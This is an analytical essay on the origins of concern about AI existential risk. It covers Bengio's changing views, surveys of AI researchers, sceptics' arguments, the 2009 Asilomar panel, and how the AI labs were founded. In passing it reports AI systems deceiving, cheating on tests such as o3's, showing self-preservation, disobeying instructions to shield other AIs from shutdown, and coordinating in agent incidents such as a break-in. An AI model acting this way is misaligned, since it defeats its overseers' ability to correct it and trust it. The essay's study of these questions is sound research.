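In July 2024, Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* replied at length to people who thought there was little to fear. It answers the hope that companies will simply tell their systems to behave well. Developers might give a system a main goal and a set of safety rules in ordinary language. If the system can reach the goal while obeying every reasonable reading of the rules, there is no problem. If it can't, it will search for a reading that lets it reach the goal, much as a company's lawyers search for loopholes. The rules are therefore most likely to fail on difficult tasks, and a test that uses only easy ones may miss the problem.

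He also argues that critics need very strong evidence before they conclude there is nothing to worry about. That is reasonable when a mistake could be permanent, but it doesn't show how likely the mistake is. Bengio accepts that slowing down as a precaution might mean finding a cure for cancer "a bit later", which would matter a great deal to patients if the delay were long.

By then he was chairing what became the International AI Safety Report, a role he had taken on in November 2023. The report summarises research for governments and is modelled on the work of the UN's climate panel. More than 70 experts worked on it, with a panel from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. It describes wide disagreement among experts, including about loss of control, so contributing to it does not imply sharing its chairman's opinion.

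### LawZero and the evidence from model behaviour

In 2023 Bengio's case rested on how capable AI was becoming and on theory about what very capable systems would do. From 2025 he put more weight on the observed behaviour of AI systems. That May, in the Bend Bulletin's *AI deceives to survive. Does anybody care?* (2025), he said scientific evidence of deception, cheating and self-preservation had mounted over the previous six months. The next month he launched LawZero, a non-profit laboratory in Montreal. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying he created it "in response to" this evidence.

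LawZero's first $30 million came from donors including the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy. Bengio had spoken out more than two years earlier, as a university professor, so these grants can't explain his concern. The laboratory has since become less dependent on such donors. In his October 2026 letter, Bengio wrote that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to it that month.

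Its main project is what Bengio calls "Scientist AI". Such a system would learn to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, whereas today's language models first learn to predict what a person would write. The training data for a Scientist AI would separate a small number of verified facts from claims people have made. If many people in the data claimed that the Earth is flat, the system should infer that they hold a false belief. In his 80,000 Hours interview with Wiblin, Bengio says such a predictor would have no goals of its own, and could check another system's planned actions and block those likely to do harm.

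Even a harmless predictor can be useful to a dangerous agent. Bengio pointed out in the 2023 FAQ that someone could write a simple program that repeatedly queries the predictor about how to reach a goal and carries out the answers. He now hopes to build a safe agent from the predictor, but his mathematical guarantees hold only under certain training conditions and cover only what the system does of its own accord, not what it does when given bad instructions. A full-scale version would also cost billions of dollars, and critics think it may come too late.

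The new evidence has changed Bengio's reasons for concern as well as his work. In 2023 he cited the safety literature for instrumental convergence. He still uses that argument, but he now equally emphasizes Russell's other worry, that models trained to imitate human text will pick up human goals. In Bengio's view, these include staying alive and keeping control. He had mentioned imitation to Obsolete in 2023, but by April 2026 he could point to experiments in which models disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AI systems from shutdown. He finds this behavior hard to explain as a means to some further goal, though a person might do the same for a friend.

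Bengio's argument about imitation draws less on the founding figures than the rest of his case does. Yudkowsky warned in 2006 against expecting human motives in a machine, and neither he nor Omohundro was writing about systems trained on human text. A milder reading of the evidence is that a model acts out a familiar story because a test resembles one, and would behave differently in ordinary use. But a model that acted out the same story with access to real computers could still do damage.

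In a September 2026 post, Bengio applies both explanations to that summer's incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. He argues that agents with overlapping goals gain by communicating and working together, even if nobody told them to. The argument fits what happened, but he made it after the incidents, and explaining them is easier than predicting them.

Bengio has become more hopeful about preventing bad behaviour in AI, even as the evidence of it has grown. Fortune (2026) reported that he had felt "desperate" three years earlier and was now very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals. He told Wiblin that a small group using AI to seize lasting power was probably a more likely catastrophe than loss of control, because he could now see a way to avoid losing control. That ranking depends on a method nobody has yet tried at full scale. In 2023, his faith in an unfinished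 method of his own had made him think the danger was closer.

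## Researchers at large: what surveys and dissenters show

Accounts of AI risk include Russell, Hofstadter, Hinton and Bengio because they became concerned, so a list of such people can only show agreement. Suppose that AI posed no danger, and that 5% of 1,000 prominent researchers came to fear it anyway. Anyone collecting stories of researchers who became concerned would find 50, and would have no reason to interview the other 950.

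A fairer test starts with people chosen for something other than their views on AI risk. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio are now alarmed, but LeCun is not. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists experts' guesses at the probability of catastrophe, which range from 0% (LeCun) to about 50% (Hinton) to almost 100% (Yudkowsky). Three people are too few to support a conclusion, but surveys have covered thousands of their colleagues.

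### Four surveys of machine-learning authors

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. In four different years it wrote to people who had published at leading AI conferences, and its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists how many replied. The latest survey took place in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for that survey and got 2,052 replies, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

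| Survey | Researchers | Response rate | Median probability of extinction or similar | Year by which they gave machines a 50% chance of beating people at every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | just over 21% | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 2042 |

The 2016 figure comes from a question about how good or bad the arrival of such machines would be, where the worst answer was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from 2022 researchers also gave a probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The later figures in the table come from that question.

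Individual answers vary widely around the medians. In 2023 they ranged from 0% to 100%, and a minority of high answers raised the mean to 16.2%. In the latest survey, 51% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% at 25% or more. Support for safety research has also grown. In 2016, 48% wanted society to give it higher priority, according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). By the end of 2024, 72% wanted more of it, according to Portfolio.

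The 2016 result shows that some concern was widespread in the field more than six years before ChatGPT. *Superintelligence* had come out two years earlier, so the date doesn't show that these researchers became concerned independently of the rationalist and Oxford networks.

Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which surveyed researchers expected human-level machines moved 12 years closer, while their median estimate of the risk stayed at 5%. Hinton and Bengio became alarmed in the same period because they, too, had come to expect such machines sooner. Their alarm is compatible with the unchanged median because the survey's risk question has no time limit. Someone who thinks human-level machines carry a 5% risk whenever they arrive will give the same answer for 2047 as for 2059, but may still worry much more about the earlier date.

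### How the wording moves the answers

AI Impacts randomly gave each researcher one of three versions of the extinction question. The general version covered any future advance in AI, while a narrower one covered only disasters caused by people's inability to control advanced AI systems. Every disaster of that kind also counts under the general version, so the median answer to the narrower question should be no higher. In both 2022 and 2023 it was higher, at 10% against 5%. Since the versions were assigned at random, the likely explanation is that people find a disaster easier to imagine when the question names a cause. The third version, about the next 100 years, had a median of 5% in 2023, the same as the general version, which had no time limit.

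The dates researchers give are just as sensitive to how the question is framed. In the latest survey, they expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they did not expect all occupations to be automatable until 2098.

A 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues found a much larger effect. They gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Estimates of extinction risk were nearly six orders of magnitude lower, which would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million. Grace replies that someone who meant one in a million would write 0% or 1% on an ordinary form, rather than 5%, and that she knows of no other study that has found the effect. That is a reasonable defence of the median, but the experiment still suggests that many people have no settled number in mind before they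 are asked.

It is also unclear what disaster the researchers were imagining. Some commented on outcomes other than extinction, and a permanent dictatorship that used AI as a tool might count as "disempowerment". Only the version about control closely matches the argument that Yudkowsky and Bostrom made standard.

Researchers answer very differently when nobody suggests a danger to them. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024. When asked which one thing about AI worried them most, only 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control. More named malicious use (11%), other misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). The University College London team objects that AI Impacts treats researchers as forecasters, and that asking for a single probability hides how uncertain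 and varied their views are.

The two sets of results are compatible, because most researchers seem unwilling to dismiss a catastrophe but few rank it as their top concern. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about fake videos because she expects to see them this week. AI Impacts found the same order of priorities when it asked about particular scenarios in its latest survey. The spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern according to 83% of respondents, compared with 46% for a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that opinion was similarly divided among 272 experts, who could each choose three top concerns for the next five years. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 27%.

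### Who ran the surveys, and who replied

AI Impacts is close to both networks. Open Philanthropy has given it grants, and when Grace tested different invitations in 2022, she could cite affiliations with FHI and MIRI. Bostrom had also polled experts himself. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median estimate of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050.

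Grace answers that funding for such surveys is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to the respondents, at about $50 each. A separate survey of 296 researchers in 2019 gives a stronger reason to doubt that sponsorship inflated the figures. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which presents the results, reports a median of only 2% for an extremely bad outcome, even though Allan Dafoe of FHI was a co-author.

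Worried researchers might still reply more often than others. The invitations mentioned only the future of AI progress, and the logos of FHI and MIRI made no clear difference to the response rate. In a forum thread on the 2023 results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano asked how large the bias could be, and imagined that concerned researchers were three times as likely to reply. If 40% of those who replied gave at least a 10% risk, the true share would then be

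(0.4 ÷ 3) ÷ (0.4 ÷ 3 + 0.6) ≈ 18%.

So even a strong bias of this kind would leave almost one researcher in five. Selection can be stronger when people choose to attend an event about the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer to a similar question was between 40% and 60% before an event at Harvard.

The researchers had also selected themselves earlier, by choosing to work on AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that people who expect a lot from AI may be more likely to enter the field, which would make the dates they forecast too early.

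In the AI Impacts survey, researchers who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as the whole group, so that figure can't have come from committed readers of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. But some of these researchers couldn't remember ever having thought about the subject, so their answers were presumably quick guesses, which might have drawn on their knowledge of AI, a newspaper article or a film. The answers show that unease is common, but not that thousands of researchers each worked out the argument.

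### What 111 experts knew about the argument

The larger surveys don't show whether researchers know the arguments they are judging. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at one large conference, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the survey.

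The 111 experts rated their knowledge of four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. They then rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
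| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Human-level AI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| People can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Two figures in Field's abstract don't match his results. The first is a minor difference: he gives 78% for the first statement in the abstract and 77% in the body of the paper. He also writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in his results 21% is the share who knew the term well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. So at least 37% had heard of it, although most of the experts probably couldn't have explained it.

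The 77% is weaker evidence of alarm than it looks. Since 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. Someone can consistently want engineers to take a danger seriously and think campaigners exaggerate it.

Field's results show that people can share the concern without the networks' vocabulary. Of those surveyed, 51% expected drives for self-preservation and 63% were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, so at least 14% expected such drives without being familiar with the standard argument for them. They may have got the idea from their own work or from science fiction.

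In the same survey, the least concerned experts were also the least familiar with the networks' terms, which is a reason to think the networks' writing matters. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of checking AI systems' work, 15% thought AI could always be turned off, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 26 of the 111 experts knew the term, so that 15% is about four people. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.23 with the belief that risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

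### Why knowledge and concern go together

Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature, and that more researchers would worry if they read its arguments. His own experiment gives this little support. Each expert read one of four short texts, including a passage by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's essay and a news article used as a comparison. Opinions then moved slightly towards concern, but the change was small enough that it could have been chance. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each text, and a passage that takes under five minutes to read is a poor test of how far a book could change someone's mind.

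Interest in AI risk may also come before knowledge of the arguments. A researcher who already worries about AI has a reason to read what others have written, and will soon meet the term "instrumental convergence", while a colleague who thinks the subject is silly won't bother. Bengio doesn't fit either account neatly, since he knew Russell's argument but set it aside until ChatGPT changed his view of how soon advanced AI might arrive.

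A third possibility is that the link exists only among the people who replied. Suppose that half of 400 researchers are concerned and that half of each camp knows the safety literature, so concern and familiarity are unrelated. If the 100 sceptics who know the literature are tired of the subject and only 50 of them reply, while everyone else does, sceptics make up 33% of familiar respondents (50 out of 150) but still 50% of unfamiliar ones. A survey would show that familiarity goes with concern even though neither affected the other.

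The safety researchers add to the problem because a fellowship had selected them for their interest and they knew the terms from their job. Field also found that the most concerned people knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. A sceptic could use that result to argue, just as fairly, that alarm comes from not knowing enough engineering. Choosing between these explanations would require questioning the same researchers several times over some years to see whether their reading or their opinions changed first.

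### LeCun, Mitchell and Marcus

Some sceptics know the arguments well. In Toronto in June 2023, LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, Hofstadter's former student, debated the threat from AI against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of neural networks, has written about AI risk for years. LeCun, Mitchell and Marcus have seen the same chatbots as Hinton and Bengio but don't think human extinction is likely.

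LeCun mainly rejects the premise about control. In a 2019 article in *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people want to dominate one another because evolution gave them that drive, and that intelligence alone doesn't produce it. This is a good answer to Wiener's comparison of machines with slaves, but it doesn't address Omohundro's chess-playing robot, which resists shutdown without any such drive. Russell made the same point to LeCun online that autumn, using the example of a robot that fetches coffee. LeCun replied that nobody clever enough to build such a machine would be stupid enough to give it that objective without safeguards.

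By then LeCun and Russell had narrowed their disagreement a good deal. LeCun could accept that a badly designed machine would resist being switched off, and Russell could accept that a well-designed one would not. They still disagreed about how reliably designers will foresee what a machine might do, and whether designers will get a second chance when they fail.

Mitchell discussed Russell's argument in *The New York Times* in 2019. She doubted that a machine could be far more intelligent than people and still lack the common sense to see that they don't want it to solve climate change by killing them. She argued that because human intelligence develops together with goals, values and social understanding, there is no reason to expect a machine to have intelligence without the rest.

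Russell answers that a machine can know what people want and still pursue something else, as OpenAI's o3 seemed to do when it cheated on tests. The example counts against the hope that good aims come automatically with a better understanding of people. It doesn't refute Mitchell, because o3 was far from the kind of general intelligence she had in mind.

Marcus accepts more of the case than the other two, and he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023. He worries about criminals and governments using unreliable AI systems, and about companies connecting them to everything. But he doubts that language models alone will lead to general intelligence, and he thinks people are too resourceful and widely scattered for extinction to be likely. He therefore disputes the premise about ability, at least for current designs, and part of the premise about irreversibility.

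The reply to Marcus on extinction is that people could survive in large numbers and still lose control permanently. Researchers are also divided over how close AI is to human-level ability. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, in which 52% thought that human-level AI needed a fundamental breakthrough, as Marcus and LeCun do. In response to another question, 22% said it already existed. Even so, 64% considered it at least somewhat plausible that an AI system able to improve itself would be a major risk to humanity within five years.

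These sceptics are as much a selected group as the converts. Journalists and debate organisers look for well-known people on each side, and Mitchell and Marcus both come from cognitive science, where doubts about neural networks are common. Each sceptic's doubts are evidence against the argument for catastrophe, but the three sceptics' views are not independent findings, and neither are those of Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter.

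### The employees' letter of July 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories are a much broader group than a few famous professors, and some can see unreleased models and internal test results. AI Impacts probably surveys too few such employees, because the leading companies now publish less at the conferences from which it draws its sample.

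The signatures show how many people were willing to sign, but not what share of their colleagues agreed. The people who signed also work in the same few buildings, use the same models and read one another's messages. Statisticians have a simple formula for the effect of such links. If *n* people's errors all have a correlation of *r* with one another, the average of their judgements is only as reliable as that of

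*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*]

independent people. With 1,100 people and a correlation of 0.1, which is fairly weak, the result is about ten. With 11,000 people it is still about ten, so after a certain point more signatures add almost nothing. The formula applies equally to the thousands of researchers who answered AI Impacts.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human experts. These shouldn't be counted as 241 separate opinions, because developers train their models on much the same text, which probably includes reports of the surveys themselves.

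Interviews show more clearly what individual employees think, but the selection bias is even stronger. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has published conversations with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. Another interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her too, since the company pays her.

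## Would the concern have emerged without the founding figures?

Every recent survey, letter and interview about AI risk came after Yudkowsky and Bostrom had written about it, so any account of what would have happened since 2000 without them is partly guesswork. But "the concern" covers at least five things, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

| | Would it have emerged? | When | In what form |
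|---|---|---|---|
| The idea that machines could escape human control | Yes, it already had | By 1965 | Stories, warnings and a few papers |
| Alarm among leading scientists | Very probably | Within a few years of machines that converse well | More about ability and misuse, less about machines' goals |
| A research field | Probably | After 2012, later than the real one | A branch of machine learning and software verification |
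| Safety work inside AI companies | Yes for faulty products, uncertain for loss of control | After the first expensive failures | Testing, filters and reliability |
| Today's vocabulary and policy agenda | Not in its present form | No date applies | Terms and rules from engineering, security and law |

### What multiple discovery can show

Sociologists speak of multiple discovery when several people reach the same idea without learning it from one another. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that more than one person had made at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor, according to the summary in AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*

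The sociologist Robert Merton developed the idea in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), which describes two preconditions for multiple discoveries. The necessary knowledge and tools must have accumulated, and a fair number of investigators must have turned their attention to the problem. Merton added that scholars had repeatedly rediscovered this hypothesis itself for at least a century and a half.

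In a 1961 paper Merton had gone further and proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, even those that only one person seems to have made. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, which quotes the paper, gives the example of Henry Cavendish. Many of his discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other people made them again. Merton thought one genius does the work of many less talented scientists, so without the genius the same results come later. If he was right, a world without Yudkowsky and Bostrom would have had the same ideas after some delay.

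A list of multiple discoveries is limited evidence because it leaves out the discoveries that nobody else was close to making. The forum post *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* observes that nobody seems to have compiled a matching list of those. Newer methods have a similar gap. *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy's review of the evidence, describes a researcher who searched medical literature for pairs of papers that later authors keep citing together in the same brackets. He found 10,927 pairs, many of which journals had published back to back. This is a clever way to find simultaneous discoveries, but it is hard to work out from it what share of all discoveries are simultaneous.

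Shared influences are a bigger problem for AI risk. If two students separately solve the same equation after the same lecture, this shows that the lecture was enough to make the solution findable, but it doesn't show that either student could have found it without the lecture. Merton made a similar point when he wrote that scientists far apart still respond to "much the same social and intellectual forces". People can also make the same mistake independently, as when astronomers in many places concluded that the Sun goes round the Earth.

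Reward misspecification comes closest of any part of the argument to a true multiple discovery. Wiener reasoned his way to it using the example of a bottle factory, Sims saw it in simulated creatures that fell over, and Randløv and Alstrøm saw it in a simulated bicycle that rode in circles. The later cases needed no common text, because anyone running the programs could see the fault. Instrumental convergence is a weaker case. Good in 1970, Minsky with his Riemann hypothesis example, and Omohundro in 2007 all came near it or reached it, but they belonged to a fairly small intellectual world, and by 2008 Omohundro was in touch with people at Yudkowsky's institute.

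### Thirty-five years without a field

The idea that machines might escape control did not depend on the founding figures. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, Isaac Asimov's robot stories and the film *2001* had made it familiar to people who never read computing journals. Serious writers also kept returning to it. Burden et al. mention a paper written after Good's, "The Ignorance Explosion", in which Lukasiewicz also feared that ultraintelligent machines would take over and make people redundant.

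Familiarity with the idea did not produce a research field, however. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute 35 years after Good's paper, and neither Good's call for an association nor Vinge's essay had led to a field before then. Anyone who says that the field was bound to appear has to explain this delay.

Merton's two preconditions offer an explanation. Much of the knowledge existed, but attention was lacking because the machines of the 1970s and 1980s could do very little that might frighten anyone. A worried reader of Vinge could also reasonably assume that AI researchers were dealing with the risk. Those researchers had plenty of other problems to work on and reputations to protect, whereas Yudkowsky, at 20, had no degree and no academic career to lose.

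A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much the gap should count. Suppose that, without the founding figures, there is some chance each year that somebody else founds a lasting field.

| Yearly chance | Chance of no field from 1965 to 1999 | Chance that someone founds one from 2000 to 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% throughout | 2.5% | 90% |
| 2% throughout | 49% | 36% |
| 2% until 2011, then 20% | 49% | 92% |

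If the chance of someone starting the field had been a steady 10% a year, the chance of 35 empty years would be 0.9^35, or about 2.5%. The gap therefore counts heavily against the view that any bright person would soon have started the field. But we can't use it to distinguish a steady 2% chance from one that starts at 2% and jumps when neural networks begin to succeed, because the two are identical until 2012. Whether the field would have emerged by the time of ChatGPT depends almost entirely on how much improvements in machines would have changed people's behaviour, and the empty decades provide no evidence about that.

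### The Asilomar panel

Mainstream AI researchers looked at the question once before AI systems improved. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. He chaired the 25-member panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 19 members who met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 2009. Andrew Ng, who had worked with Russell on inverse reinforcement learning, attended, but Russell was not on the panel.

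Horvitz and Selman chose Asilomar partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of moving genes between organisms, after halting some of their own experiments.

The panel's terms of reference, published by AAAI, describe the concerns it was meant to answer, citing Good on the intelligence explosion, Vinge on the singularity, Asimov's laws for robots, and popular films. Horvitz gave the same account in The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). He had felt that the association would eventually have to make a statement, "given the rising voice of the technorati" and of people who feared intelligent machines. Some panellists also sensed urgency among the public because of Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of it.

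None of these documents mentions Yudkowsky or Bostrom. The association was responding to a public discussion that it traced to Good, Vinge, Kurzweil and films, so that discussion reached the field's leaders without being attributed to either man. The rationalist network may still have contributed to it. Kurzweil spoke at the 2006 Stanford summit that Yudkowsky's institute co-sponsored, and Horvitz dated the change in mood to the previous five to eight years, roughly as long as the institute had existed.

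*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reports that the panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The group that dealt with these matters suggested telling the public how unlikely they were and explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and it wanted attention to return to nearer problems. The biologists of 1975 had suddenly gained a new power to alter genes, whereas AI researchers openly described their own progress as somewhat disappointing.

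But the panellists agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable to minimise unexpected outcomes. Some also wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion, so that researchers could study its likelihood and risks. These proposals are recognisable as a very modest plan for a safety field.

Members of the panel also disagreed more than its summary suggests. David McAllester, who chaired the group on control, thought machines would definitely overtake people eventually and might do so within a couple of decades. According to *The Singularity* (2009), a blog post by a computer scientist who had talked with him and disagreed completely, he expected that people would become able to converse easily with computers, which they would first notice when automated help systems became helpful, and that a computer would later begin to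 improve itself repeatedly. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University told The New York Times that the meeting had changed his thinking, but the issue he now wanted to speak out about was the collection of personal data.

The panel is good evidence that in 2009 the idea alone did not worry most of the field's leaders, even when they met to discuss it. It is weaker evidence about what they would have thought in 2023, because one main reason for their calm was slow progress, and progress had sped up by then.

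### What changed the scientists' minds

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about 2014, Selman recalls that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them too alarmist. Five years later, he says, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their view, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work after more than fifty years. Researchers had developed methods for planning and reasoning on the assumption that somebody would give the machine a description of its surroundings. Now that systems were beginning to see and hear, all those methods could be put to use.

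The other causes Selman listed were far more computing power and data for neural networks, whose main ideas dated from the 1980s, and commercial interest on a scale new to the field. None of this came from Yudkowsky or Bostrom. But *Superintelligence* appeared in the same period, and the Future of Life Institute hosts the slides, so the field he was describing had heard something from outside.

Horvitz's own route is a little more clearly independent of the founding figures. He proposed a hundred-year study of AI to Stanford University in early 2014, and the university accepted in June, just before Bostrom's book came out. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) lists 18 topics for the study, including loss of control. Horvitz asks whether loss of control is possible, how it might happen, and what people could do in advance. He is far from alarmed, and writes that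 anxieties need attention "even if they are unwarranted". He also thought that delays in bringing useful AI to hospitals and roads were likely to go on doing more harm than the applications people feared. The programme shows that the mainstream could decide to study loss of control without being frightened into it, but also that the topic might have stayed a low priority.

Strong evidence of rapid progress would probably have turned this interest into alarm for some researchers, as it did for Hofstadter, Hinton and Bengio. But Hofstadter never argued that machines' aims would be dangerous, and Bengio took that argument from other people. So researchers would probably have worried about job losses, fakery, weapons and being outclassed by machines, at least until somebody made Russell's case against giving machines fixed objectives. Russell might well have made it himself, since he was already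 asking in 1995 what would happen if AI succeeded.

### How the laboratories began

The founding figures also influenced the evidence itself, because people from the two networks helped to start the companies that built much of it.

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, became interested in superintelligent machines partly through influences outside the rationalist network. Around 2000 he worked in New York for Ben Goertzel, an entrepreneur who was trying to build general AI, and he later credited one of Kurzweil's books with persuading him that it might arrive within decades. He then studied in Switzerland under the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. His doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), defined intelligence mathematically as how well an agent performs on average across all the tasks a computer could set, with simpler tasks counting for more. It ended by discussing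 the dangers of a machine that scored very highly on this measure. A Canadian offshoot of the Singularity Institute gave him a $10,000 prize for his research, so by 2008 he also had a connection with the rationalist network.

Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. That August, he and Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, where they met the investor Peter Thiel, who funded much of Yudkowsky's institute. According to later press accounts, Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel. Thiel became one of DeepMind's first backers, as did Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who created Skype, whom Yudkowsky's writing had convinced that AI was dangerous.

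OpenAI followed in December 2015. Sam Altman, a co-founder, had recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on his blog that February. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early funder, had also praised the book, and he wanted a rival to Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was probably teasing Yudkowsky, who wanted such companies to stop, so he may have exaggerated, but the dates and investors make the remark plausible.

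Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first investment round, which raised $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supports Open Philanthropy, also invested.

| Company | Founded | Links to the networks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | Legg's prize, the meeting with Thiel at the summit, Tallinn's investment |
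| OpenAI | 2015 | Altman and Musk had both praised Bostrom's book |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Tallinn and Moskovitz invested, and Amodei had advised Open Philanthropy |

Much of the technology came from people with no such links. Ng, who had recently served on the mostly sceptical Asilomar panel, co-founded Google's neural network laboratory in 2011. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017. Sales to video-game players had for years funded the development of the chips used to train these models.

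### ChatGPT as a product and as evidence

ChatGPT combined Google's design with two things that OpenAI had pursued unusually hard. One was scale, since the company kept spending more on larger models. The other was training on human feedback, which works as follows:

1. A person sees two answers from a model and picks the better one.
2. A second network studies many such choices and learns to predict which answer a person would prefer.
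3. The developers train the original model to produce answers that the second network scores highly.

Christiano, Amodei, Legg and three colleagues published an influential version of this method in 2017. They meant it as safety research. If nobody can write down a good objective, as Russell argued, a system might learn one from people's judgements instead. OpenAI later used the method to turn a model that only continued text into one that followed instructions, which is a large part of why ChatGPT was so easy to use.

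The rationalist and Oxford networks helped bring about ChatGPT, which led Bengio to revise his timetable. They had encouraged OpenAI's founders, and researchers with ties to them had worked on the chatbot's training. Without Yudkowsky and Bostrom, Bengio might have had nothing like it to test in November 2022, and his alarm would then have come later. This makes his concern less independent of the two men, and the same is true for anyone else whose concern began with ChatGPT.

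The delay might have been short. Google announced PaLM, one of the models that impressed Hinton, seven months before ChatGPT. But PaLM wasn't independent of OpenAI's influence either, because by then Google was competing with OpenAI's earlier models.

The history doesn't make ChatGPT worse evidence of what machines can do. Suppose a few villagers who fear a flood persuade the council to put a gauge in the river. Some years later, a neighbour who has never listened to them reads the gauge, sees that the water is rising, and becomes worried. There would have been no gauge without the villagers, but the river would have been just as high. Their fear would spoil the evidence only if they could change the reading. OpenAI could have chosen flattering examples for a demonstration, but it could not choose what millions of users typed, and Bengio spent his first weeks with ChatGPT looking for failures.

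The comparison is too generous in one respect, because a gauge doesn't affect the water, whereas the companies that the networks helped start also made AI advance faster. The rise of ChatGPT therefore shows how quickly AI improves with those companies, but is little evidence of how quickly it would have improved without them. The world with the companies is the one that matters for judging the actual danger.

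### Two imagined histories

Any company that sold language models would have had commercial reasons to stop them from insulting customers or inventing prices. Whether such a company would also have prepared for loss of control is much less clear, and people who have tried to imagine a history without the founding figures disagree.

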